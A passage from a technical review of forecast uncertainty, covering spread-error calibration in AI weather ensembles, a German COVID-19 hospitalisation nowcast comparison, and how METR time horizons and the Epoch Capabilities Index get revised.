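where $\sigma^2$ is the true variance in each case and the noise is the error in estimating it from a few members. In one of their simulated settings, the true variance differs between cases by about 26% of its average. Their formula then gives a slope of 0.89 with 250 members, 0.24 with 11 and 0.06 with three. A flat slope therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts are bad.

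The flattened slope is still the right one for someone who will always see the same number of forecasts, since it describes how informative that noisy spread is. It would be wrong for a different number of forecasts. For example, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has 11 members in its archive of reconstructed long-range forecasts but 101 in its live ones, so a slope learned from the archive would give too little weight to the live spread.

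### How well spread predicts error

Traditional ensembles nearly always show a positive relation between spread and error, but their spread is typically too small, according to *Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors* (2012). Using this relation can improve forecasts very little. In the temperature tests in *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, a variance that depended on spread did no better on new data than a constant variance based on past errors. Multiplying the spread by a single factor, without a floor, did worse than ignoring the spread. *Probabilistic temperature forecasting* explains that one factor can't correct both the average spread and how much the spread varies.

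Spaeth and Roberts found that, for ECMWF's temperature forecasts four weeks ahead, the slopes differed significantly from those of a perfect ensemble of the same size over only about 15% of the area. This is encouraging about the forecasts' quality, but ten members are still a rather poor guide to which weeks will have large errors.

Developers of AI weather models usually report the ratio of average spread to typical error, which should be 1. Recent models differ in how close they come:

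- In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), the ratio is within 4% of 1 from the third day on.
- In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), it averages 0.96 to 0.97 over the first ten days for most variables, but it is only 0.43 to 0.68 at the starting time.
- The regional model in *HRRRCast* (2025) has a ratio of about 0.6, so its typical errors are much larger than its spread.

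The ratio can be 1 even when spread does not predict error. Suppose the squared spread is 1 on half the days and 3 on the rest, while the expected squared error is always 2. The ratio is 1, but $b$ is zero. Intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes would cover 76% on low-spread days and 96% on the rest.

Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026), in *Xaurora*, tested for this by grouping forecasts by their spread. Errors in their AI ensemble rose with spread, but the ensemble was overconfident where its spread was low. Rescaling the members' deviations from the average corrected the overall ratio and improved scores by up to 15%. The overconfidence at low spread remained because multiplication changes little where the members already agree. A floor like $a$ would address those cases.

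Coverage can also be poor when the ratio is good. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) checked temperature and precipitation forecasts for 2022 to 2024 from three leading models, GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM. Most of the intervals were too narrow, and coverage was worse for extremes, when users most need a reliable interval.

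A correction learned for one quantity may not suit another. In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026) made ensembles by randomly changing the internal parameters of trained AI models. These changes shifted a member's whole map up or down. In one version, the spread of the map-wide average ten days ahead was about 1.8 times its error, even though that version did comparatively well on the usual ratio. So anyone who publishes an average or an index should estimate $a$ and $b$ for that figure rather than for its parts.

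### Too few past cases

Estimating $b$ takes far more cases than estimating an average error, because single squared errors vary so much. If the squared spread has a standard deviation across cases of half its mean, and the average squared error equals the average squared spread, the standard error of $b$ is roughly $2.8/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ past cases. Ten years of quarterly forecasts give a standard error of about 0.45, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 800 cases. If shared error makes the average squared error five times the average squared spread, the standard error after ten years is above 2, which makes the estimate too imprecise to be useful.

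With a short record, the simplest solution is to set $b$ to zero and use the average past squared error as $a$. The temperature tests suggest that this may make the intervals only slightly worse. Ten independent errors determine the standard deviation to within about 22%, and a t distribution can allow for this uncertainty by making a 90% interval about 10% wider.

A constant width is risky when forecasters suddenly disagree much more than ever before. One alternative is to fix $b$ at a theoretical value, such as $1/N$ for an average of forecasts with independent individual errors, and estimate only $a$. As another compromise, *Probabilistic Temperature Forecasting with a Heteroscedastic Autoregressive Ensemble Postprocessing model* (2019) blends a width based on past errors with one based on the current spread, which also leaves only one weight to choose.

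Asch and colleagues use a rule that starts without any record and adjusts the interval after each outcome. It adds a margin $c$ to both ends and updates it by

$$c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\text{miss} - \alpha)$$

where "miss" is 1 if the value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the intended share of misses, and $\eta$ sets the speed. For a 90% interval, a miss widens each side by $0.9\eta$ and a hit narrows it by $0.1\eta$. On daily forecasts for the whole globe, average coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days. Quarterly forecasts would take years. If $\eta$ is 0.5 points and the margin has to grow by one point, coverage over the first 40 quarters is 85% instead of 90%.

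If the combined forecast has no track record, the forecaster has to estimate its error from other records. The three growth estimates of 28 October 2026 give a prediction standard deviation of 0.35 points. Past revisions from BEA's first estimate to its second suggest another 0.59, for a combined standard deviation of 0.68. After a small adjustment for the average revision, the 90% interval runs from 2.0% to 4.2%, and the November figure of 4.3% falls just outside it. This interval allows for revisions but not for the errors that forecasters share in predicting the first estimate. The New York model's past errors against later figures include both and give a much wider range, from 0.6% to 5.4%.

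## Testing eight nowcasts of German hospital admissions

Wolffram and colleagues tested combined nowcasts in real time, while the data were still changing. Every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, eight models estimated how many COVID-19 hospitalisations Germany would eventually record for that day and for each of the 28 days before it. Academic groups ran six of the models, and the other two were run by the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's public health agency, and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The organisers registered their evaluation criteria as the study began, which left them less room to choose measures that suited the results.

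The hospitalisation count is unusual in that it covers everyone whose positive test the authorities registered in a given seven-day period and who went into hospital, in that week or later. The wait between test and admission therefore adds to the reporting delay. The same-day count included only 50 to 60% of the hospitalisations it eventually contained. After 14 days it included about 85%, and after 70 days it still rose by more than 3%.

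German politicians tied restrictions to the first published figure, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9 hospitalisations per 100,000 people. Same-day data were more than 75% complete in Bremen but less than 50% complete in Saxony. A first figure of 3 could therefore mean a final figure of just under 4 in Bremen and over 6 in Saxony.

### How the nowcasts scored

The organisers combined the nowcasts by taking either the mean or the median of the teams' quantiles at each of the seven levels. They used the weighted interval score to compare everything with the data as they stood on 8 August 2022.

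Averaged over all target days, most models cut the error of the raw data by about 80%. The best, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, cut it by about 90% at the national level. But for the latest four days, the mean combination did better than any single model. Across the states, for which Ilmenau made no nowcasts, the combination led for the latest 12 days. Users most need nowcasts for these recent days, because the raw data are least complete. The combination also almost never ranked near the bottom, and it was available more reliably than nearly all the single models, which failed on some days because of technical problems.

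Almost all the intervals were too narrow. The Ilmenau model was the only one that came close to its stated coverage for most target days. A model from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology came close for the last few. Both based the width of their intervals on the errors of their past nowcasts, whereas most of the other models relied on their assumptions about randomness.

Such assumptions can go wrong when a model adds up nowcasts for smaller groups. RKI's model did this for parts of the population and assumed their errors were independent. If 16 groups each have an error with a standard deviation of 10, their total has a standard deviation of 40 if the errors are independent, but 160 if they are perfectly correlated. When the RKI team reran its model with strongly correlated errors, the intervals widened and the scores improved, though coverage was still too low. A team from LMU Munich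 also improved its scores in a rerun by basing its interval widths on past errors.

The Karlsruhe model was the simplest of the eight that used a reporting triangle. It had a programming error in the calculation of the widths, which went undetected until Johnson and colleagues rebuilt the model. Correcting it lowered the score by 12% nationally and 9% across age groups. In their version, 95% intervals covered 96% of the values and 50% intervals covered 55%, measured against the counts after 40 days. The central estimates were still rather poor because the model ignored weekday patterns in reporting. They tended to be too low on Mondays and too high on Fridays and Saturdays. Johnson and colleagues improved the age-group scores by 7% by estimating delays separately for each weekday.

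### A maximum delay that was too short

Most teams assumed that no report would take longer than about 40 days. Their nowcasts therefore left out the later reports and were slightly too low, as were the combined nowcasts. The Ilmenau team allowed for delays of up to 84 days.

The bias reduced interval coverage most for older dates. Suppose 5% of hospitalisations are reported after the cut-off, so every nowcast is 5% too low. If a same-day nowcast also has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%, its 95% interval still covers the final value 92% of the time. For a date four weeks back, most reports are in and the random error might be only 1.5%. A 95% interval based on that error would cover the final value just 8% of the time. In the German study, some models' intervals for 28 days back missed nearly all the final values.

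Reruns suggest that the maximum delay only partly explains Ilmenau's success. With a limit of 42 days, its model scored only slightly worse nationally and about the same across age groups. The model tended to overestimate how many reports would arrive within the limit, which offset the reports that arrived later. But the Karlsruhe model clearly improved when the team raised its limit from 40 to 80 days, and came close to Ilmenau's performance across age groups.

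The organisers thought that giving the Ilmenau model more weight might have offset the other models' shared error, but they saw no obvious way to choose such weights in real time.

### Sudden changes in reporting

In mid-November 2021, COVID-19 patients overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony, and reporting suddenly slowed. Most of the models relied on earlier delays, so the low number of reports made their estimates of hospitalisations too low. The combined nowcast was far too low as well. Taking the median instead of the mean can't help when most of the forecasts are wrong in the same direction. The organisers knew about the problem in the hospitals and put a warning on their website.

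The opposite happened in Bremen, where the authorities deleted some hospitalisations from the records on 12 and 13 January 2022, presumably because the original entries were wrong. Nowcasts up to 11 January had been too high. A method that only adds late reports to the current count can't account for future deletions.

After the Easter weekend of 2022, reporting was again slower than usual and the combined nowcast for Germany was too low. The disruption also seems to have caused numerical problems in one model, Epiforecasts, which gave an extremely wide interval for Lower Saxony on 20 April. That interval greatly distorted the mean combination but did not affect the median combination.

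The Ilmenau model predicted hospitalisations from confirmed cases and assumed that the ratio between the two was constant. The Omicron variant, which replaced Delta around the turn of the year, caused milder illness, so the model's nowcasts were too high in January 2022. Averaging greatly reduced this error because the other models didn't use case numbers, but it barely reduced the error in Saxony.

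### Choosing the final value

The organisers chose the version of 8 August 2022 as the final one because they had expected the data to be stable after 100 days, but the counts kept rising. Late reports had 259 days to arrive for the first day of the study and only 100 for the last, so the teams were in effect predicting a slightly different quantity each day.

The choice of vintage affected the rankings. With later vintages, the scores of every model except Ilmenau's got steadily worse, because nowcasts that were already too low were even further below the revised counts. Ilmenau's score first improved and then levelled off. With the latest vintages, it beat the mean combination even for the most recent week. The organisers also tried using the count 40 days after each date as the final value, which matched the limit most teams had assumed for revisions. The combinations then clearly led.

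Rieger and colleagues scored the same-day national nowcasts against a much later version of the data, from 8 February 2024. The table shows each nowcast's typical error (root mean squared error, in hospitalisations) and how often it correctly showed whether the count had risen or fallen over the previous seven days.

| Nowcast | Maximum delay in days | Typical error | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
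| Ilmenau | 84 | 648 | 85% |
| RKI | 40 | 810 | 72% |
| RIVM (Dutch public health institute) | 42 | 820 | 83% |
| Median combination | – | 832 | 82% |
| Mean combination | – | 841 | 82% |
| LMU Munich | 40 | 979 | 80% |
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | none stated | 1,048 | 78% |
| Stockholm University | 35 | 1,127 | 81% |
| Karlsruhe | 40 | 1,161 | 74% |
| Epiforecasts | 40 | 1,513 | 77% |

Three single models had smaller squared errors than either combination. The later vintage is only part of the reason, since the Dutch model had often beaten the combinations on squared error with the August data too. Its intervals were too narrow, which worsens the weighted interval score but doesn't affect the squared error. RKI's model had the second smallest squared error but was the worst at showing whether admissions were rising or falling. It was right 98% of the time when it showed a fall, but only 60%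 of the time when it showed a rise. The differences between models in showing direction are uncertain, however, because their confidence intervals overlap.

A later vintage is not necessarily a better standard. Some of the very late additions were probably people who went into hospital long after their positive test, often for another reason, so they are a poor measure of the burden of COVID-19 at the time of the test. Wolffram and colleagues kept to the registered date for their main results but concluded that a fixed period would have been a better target. A fixed period gives every date the same time for revisions, and it means the teams don't have to guess how long to wait for late reports.

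### Rescaling a nowcast from its past errors

Amaral and colleagues reused these nowcasts to test whether past errors could improve the models and their combination. They treated the count after 40 days as final and obtained a version of the Ilmenau model with the same 40-day limit. They used the first 70 days of the study only for learning and tested on the remaining 81 days, from 8 February to 29 April 2022.

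Their correction changes only the part of a nowcast that is still uncertain. Let $q_\alpha$ be the quantile that a model issues on date $s$ for date $t$, and $y_{t,s}$ the count for date $t$ so far. The rescaled quantile is

$$q'_\alpha = y_{t,s} + \phi_\alpha\,(q_\alpha - y_{t,s}), \qquad \phi_\alpha > 0$$

If 40 reports are in and a model's 95% interval runs from 70 to 92, multiplying the amount above 40 by 0.8 at the lower end and 1.3 at the upper end widens the interval to 64 to 108. Because the factors are positive, a quantile above the current count stays above it. Each quantile level needs its own factor because widening an interval moves its lower end down and its upper end up. In the most flexible version, the factors also depend on how many days ago the target date was.

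To choose a factor, the researchers searched for the value with the lowest average quantile score over up to 90 past days:

$$\text{QS}_\alpha(q, y) = 2\,\big(\mathbb{1}(y \le q) - \alpha\big)(q - y)$$

At the 97.5% level, each hospitalisation by which the final value exceeds the quantile adds 39 times as much to the score as each one by which it falls short. The average score is lowest when the final value exceeds the quantile in 2.5% of cases. The weighted interval score is the average of the scores at the seven levels.

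Rescaling improved the scores and coverage of nearly every model. It widened the LMU model's narrow intervals and removed most of the downward bias from the Süddeutsche Zeitung model. It did little for the Karlsruhe model, whose errors depended on the day of the week, because it applied the same factor on Mondays and Fridays.

### Learning before the final values are known

With a 40-day target, the latest date with a known final value is already 40 days old. On 1 March 2022, for example, a team could check its nowcasts for dates up to 20 January but no later. If the models had started to make different errors in February, a correction based only on final values would have missed the change.

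Amaral and colleagues therefore used current nowcasts in place of the missing final values. On 1 March, the count for 10 February would not be final for another three weeks, but 19 days of late reports had already come in. This made the median of the current mean combination a good estimate of the final count, and the researchers could compare the models' original nowcasts for 10 February with it.

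Including these stand-ins gave almost every model a better score than leaving out the unfinished dates. A more elaborate version used the combination's whole distribution instead of its median, to allow for the uncertainty in the stand-ins. It took much longer to compute and made little difference.

The method has two weaknesses. A stand-in contains any error the models still share, so it can't reveal a cut-off that is too short for all of them. For the last few days, it is also nearly as uncertain as the nowcasts it is used to check. A model that stays close to the average will look accurate on those days even if the average is wrong.

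### Why better models made a worse combination

The plain mean and median combinations scored better than every individual model, even after the models were rescaled. Rescaling improved the individual models, but their average then scored worse than both the plain average and some of the rescaled models, although its coverage was better. Rescaling the combination instead gave similar results.

Amaral and colleagues suggest that rescaling made the models too similar. They measured the distances between the models' distributions and confirmed that rescaling had brought them closer together. The identity for squared errors shows how a correction can reduce the models' average error and still make their averaged forecast worse. Suppose the models have an average squared error of 100 and a disagreement of 50, so the squared error of the averaged forecast is 50. If a correction lowers the average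 squared error to 90 but the disagreement to 35, the squared error of the averaged forecast rises to 55.

Lost diversity explains the other result less convincingly. Rescaling after averaging leaves the eight models as different as before, yet the score was about equally bad. Errors in estimating the factors could explain both results, since seven quantile levels and 29 target days require 203 factors, estimated from at most 90 days of data. The correction helps a model with a large bias more than these errors hurt it, but the plain average had much less bias to correct.

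The choice of final value may have mattered here too. Rescaling, unlike weighting, can correct an error that all the models share, but the 40-day target had already removed most of the shared bias caused by the short maximum delay. Rescaling the combination might well have helped more if it had been scored against the August data, although forecasters would have had to wait months for the final values to learn from.

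### Weighting the eight models

The simplest weights in the study are proportional to the inverse of each model's average past score. For model $i$ and quantile level $\alpha$,

$$w_{i,\alpha} = \frac{1/\overline{\text{QS}}_{i,\alpha}}{\sum_j 1/\overline{\text{QS}}_{j,\alpha}}$$

Three models with average scores of 40, 50 and 100 would get weights of 45%, 36% and 18%. The method doesn't require searching for the best weights, and the weights change only gradually as new scores come in.

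This weighting scored slightly better than the plain average, but Amaral and colleagues consider the difference too small to be meaningful. It did improve coverage at the national and age-group levels, because a model can have different weights at different quantiles. The Dutch model tended to be too high and got little weight at the 2.5% quantile, while the LMU model tended to be too low and got little weight at the 97.5% quantile, which widened the combined interval at both ends. At the median, the weights were nearly equal.

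A more flexible method raises the inverse scores to a power $\theta$ before turning them into weights, and then rescales the result. It estimates both $\theta$ and the scaling factor from past data. With $\theta = 0$ all weights are equal, and with $\theta = 2$ the three models above would get 56%, 36% and 9%. At the national level, this method scored worse than the plain average, and its weights sometimes jumped from one day to the next. It scored very slightly better than the average across the states, which provide 16 times as much data, but worse again across age groups. This fits the usual explanation of the forecast combination puzzle.

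Dropping the weaker models didn't help much either. An average of the three or four models with the best recent scores was nearly as accurate as the average of all eight, and only a few fixed selections did slightly better than all eight. A public health agency could therefore save work by running fewer models, but shouldn't expect more accurate nowcasts.

None of these methods deals directly with models that are nearly the same. The researchers mention sorting the models into a few distinct groups as a possible next step.

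The test was too short to settle which method is best. It lasted less than 12 weeks, and because each count covers seven days, counts for neighbouring dates include mostly the same patients. Only 30 days with final values were available for learning when the test began. The researchers also ran all the methods afterwards, already knowing how the models had performed, and didn't have to handle the faulty or missing nowcasts they would have faced in real time.

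The weighted interval score may also understate the value of the gains in coverage, because it penalises overconfidence less than a logarithmic score would.

### Later comparisons

Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *An application of nowcasting methods*, compared models for norovirus cases in England in the winter of 2023/24. When Johnson and colleagues rescored the results, one smooth-curve model beat their simple benchmark by 35%, and a more complex Bayesian model beat it by 11%. Carrying the previous week's figures forward more than doubled the score. On 14 January 2024 all the models' estimates were too low, apparently because few reports had arrived for the last two days. Estimating delays separately for each weekday had helped with the German data, but it made the benchmark 26 to 51% worse with the norovirus data. It required older data, and the delays had since changed.

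In *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026) forecast German hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections of all kinds. Because of the earlier problems with the August vintage, they treated the value reported four weeks after the first release as final. The first release included about 75% of the admissions. To forecast the next four weeks, they turned the nowcast into 39 possible versions of the recent past, ran each forecasting model on every version, and combined the results with a linear pool. At short horizons, this worked better than using the raw data or leaving out the latest week. For the most part, the forecasts were almost as good as those made with the final values.

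The quantile average of their three forecasting models had the best overall score from November 2023 to September 2024, though most differences were not statistically significant. For age groups, it was the only forecast with the stated coverage, while some single models' 95% intervals covered only about 80% of outcomes. A quantile average can have better coverage than its components because the width of its intervals is the average of theirs, but its centre is usually more accurate. For example, if each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 and its intervals assume 1.0, its 95% intervals cover 90% of outcomes. If averaging reduces the standard deviation to 1.0, intervals of the same width cover 95%. The average still failed to predict a second winter peak, which had no precedent in the earlier seasons. The group has since started a real-time platform and registered a follow-up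 study.

Final values are harder to define if the categories change. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated estimates of each coronavirus variant's share of infections from October 2024 to June 2025. Scientists sometimes split an existing variant in two, as they did in April 2025. If a model correctly puts a variant at 30% and half of it later gets a new name, the revised data will show the original variant at 15%. After waiting 90 days for late genetic sequences to arrive, the researchers therefore classified them by the definitions in force on the day of the nowcast.

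Their baseline combined all US sequences and gave every state the same estimate. Outside California, no team's model clearly beat it, and the best one scored within 1% of it. Estimating separate trends for the states gained little because data were scarce. Idaho, Maine and Nebraska each had only one sequence in nine months. Two models built for California alone scored 1 to 2% better than the baseline, probably because they had more local data and received them sooner. Only two teams submitted full distributions for all states, so the results may not apply to other models. The baseline has also done less well since then, perhaps because it is too sensitive to outliers in the national data.

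## AI capability measurements and their revisions

Estimates of AI capability also arrive late and get revised. A late hospital report adds a patient to a count with a fixed definition, but an AI model's measured capability depends on the tasks researchers give it, so changing the tasks can change the estimate for a model released years ago.

Two measures cover enough years to show a trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates time horizons, and the research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

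### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that an AI model succeeds at 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, but it usually finishes them much faster.

Version 1.1 of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people between a second and about 30 hours, and a program can mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable human time, so an expert's estimate is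 used instead.

The AI model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks come in families of similar ones, and each task in a large family gets less weight. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ follows from the same curve:

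$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, taken from METR's data file in October. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6. The curve then predicts a 37% success rate on 30-hour tasks, the longest in the test, so that rate is still far from zero at the end of the test's range.

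To get a confidence interval, METR draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task. It refits the curve and repeats this many times. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Adding tasks would narrow the interval, but adding attempts at the same tasks would hardly do so, because AI models tend to pass a given task every time or never. Nguyen and Fithian found this in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

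The interval allows for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for errors in the human times. Alexander Barry, in a March 2026 note for METR, estimated that 80% of the expert values are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, although Barry could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

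The trend is less sensitive to such errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler also counted failed human attempts, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon changes by that factor and the growth rate stays the same.

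### How the ECI links different benchmarks

Few AI models from 2023 and 2026 have taken the same tests. The ECI connects them with item-response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI assumes that

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of AI model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the difficulty.

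For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. An AI model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, so the formula gives the same capability to a model with the first score and a model with the second, even if they had no test in common. The difficulties are estimated from the scores of models that took several benchmarks, and chains of these overlaps connect the oldest tests to the newest.

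Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses each AI model's best score across settings such as thinking effort, and corrects for lucky guesses and faulty questions. Epoch AI explains that the first version of the mathematics test FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its main problems, so a raw score of 40% counts as 70%.

The scale has no natural units. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If $c$ is the capability on the scale used for fitting, the published score is

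$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{c_m - c_{\text{Sonnet}}}{c_{\text{GPT-5}} - c_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

Adding a benchmark can therefore change old scores. Suppose GPT-5 is 2.0 units above Sonnet and a third model is 1.0 unit above GPT-5, which gives the third model an ECI of 160. If results on a new benchmark widen the gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet to 2.2 units, the third model's score falls to 159.1 even though it hasn't been tested again. New results also change the estimated difficulties of old benchmarks, which changes the scores of every model tested on them. Epoch AI says that these shifts may be slight and that it may also revisit the two fixed points.

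METR fits each AI model's curve separately, so its horizons do not move in this way. A model's horizon changes only when METR alters the tasks, the human times or the method, or tests the model again.

### The revisions of January and March 2026

Like GDP figures, these measurements need two dates, one for the AI model and one for the vintage. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes in version 1.0 of METR's data and 214 minutes in version 1.1, which METR released in January 2026. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR also switched testing software, which made little difference.

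The table shows the seven AI models with a published figure in both versions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 min (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 min (28 to 94) | 60 min (32 to 106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min (44 to 144) | 101 min (58 to 170) | +18% |
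| o3 | 94 min (48 to 165) | 121 min (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68 to 281) | 214 min (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 320 min (170 to 729) | +11% |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | −21% |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |

The revised estimate for the newer GPT-4 fell just below its old interval, and the other six stayed within theirs. But the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the yearly growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Much of the change came from the old models. GPT-4 (1106) moved down by 1.2 doublings, while GPT-5 moved up by 0.6.

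The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its earlier figures for the oldest models instead of retesting them. These doubling times are easy to confuse. METR's original plot showed a doubling time of about seven months, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives it as four months, which is close to the later estimate for the years since 2023.

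On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. A penalty on large values of $\beta$ had made all the curves slightly too flat. A strong AI model passes most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the part of its curve that covers shorter tasks, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For example, if a model's success rate is 80% at one hour, its 50% horizon is 10.1 hours with a $\beta$ of 0.60 and 11.9 hours with a $\beta$ of 0.56. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The January figures in the table still contain the mistake.

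### News, noise or a change of target

The January revisions came closer to raising the longest horizons and lowering the shortest than to doing the opposite. If the revisions had been noise, the longest would have tended to fall and the shortest to rise.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) regressed the logarithms of the new horizons on those of the old for seven AI models and found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). Regressing the revisions on the old estimates would therefore give a slope of +0.206. That slope would be zero if the revisions were news and negative if they removed noise. The new tasks seem to have stretched the scale, so that two AI models whose horizons differed by a factor of 4 in version 1.0 would differ by a factor of 5.3 in version 1.1. This stretch alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, which accounts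 for most of the change in doubling time between the versions.

METR similarly thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty, and accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". So the January revision was largely a change in what was measured, with some random error from rerunning the tests. Seven AI models are too few to be sure of this, and the lower end of Costa's interval is close to 1.

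In March, METR corrected an error in its estimates without changing what they were meant to measure. This revision is closer to removing noise, except that the error had raised the time horizons of all the strongest models, so averaging them would not have removed it.

Forecasters therefore have to specify which version of the time horizon will be used to resolve their forecast. Someone who made a forecast under version 1.0 could convert it with Costa's slope, but the conversion adds a lot of uncertainty. If one AI model's time horizon was 16 times another's in the old version, the interval for the slope implies a ratio between 17 and 47 in the new one.

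Revisions to the ECI also have different effects. Adding scores on the same benchmarks reduces noise. Adding new benchmarks changes what the index measures, at least a little, and changing the fixed points would change its units.

### Equal ratios are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve $f$:

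$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = a_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $a_j$ is the ability of AI model $j$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. The data determine the shape of $f$, which is the same for every model and can never fall.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

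To check that the curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both versions of their approach scored better on average than a straight line under all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods gave almost the same curves for the strongest models, so the finding affects the early part of the trend much more than the recent part.

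In the largest January revision, GPT-4 (1106) went from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Both values lie in the flat range, so the 57% fall probably reflects a very small difference in ability, but it considerably affected the doubling time.

METR's trend may still be a good guide to ability on these tasks, rather than to human time, as long as readers don't take the minutes too literally in the flat range. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities $a_j$ on a suitable scale, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own method did.

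The ECI's units have a similar problem. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Steady growth in the ECI and exponential growth in time horizons are therefore much the same finding on different axes. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that neither axis measures capability in equal steps.

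### How much of the evidence comes from METR

Costa examined the public evidence that forecasters use to predict AI progress. The audit is one author's work on a selected sample of 62 AI models, and it runs to 12 August 2026. Of its 71 quantitative results, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. To express this concentration, Costa squares each source's share $s_k$ and adds the squares up:

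$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2} = \frac{1}{0.542} = 1.85$$

The evidence comes from 16 sources, but it is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally large ones. Results from one programme share tasks, human completion times and a fitting method, so a mistake like the one METR corrected in March can affect dozens of results at once.

The figure depends on how one counts results. The sample has 50% and 80% horizons for 26 AI models, or 52 results. Both horizons for a model come from the same curve, so it would be reasonable to count each model once. METR's share would then be 58%, and the sample would be equivalent to about 2.9 equal sources, which is still few. The choice of AI models also affects the figure, and Costa selected many of them for an analysis of computing power and capability.

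That analysis failed for lack of data. Only seven of the 62 AI models had both a time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, rarely publish the computing power figure, and it was missing for 19 of the 27 closed models. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a computing power figure but no time horizon.

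A change in data version probably explains part of that gap. METR had measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but Costa used version 1.1, for which METR initially re-estimated only 14 of its 33 AI models.

### Missing AI models

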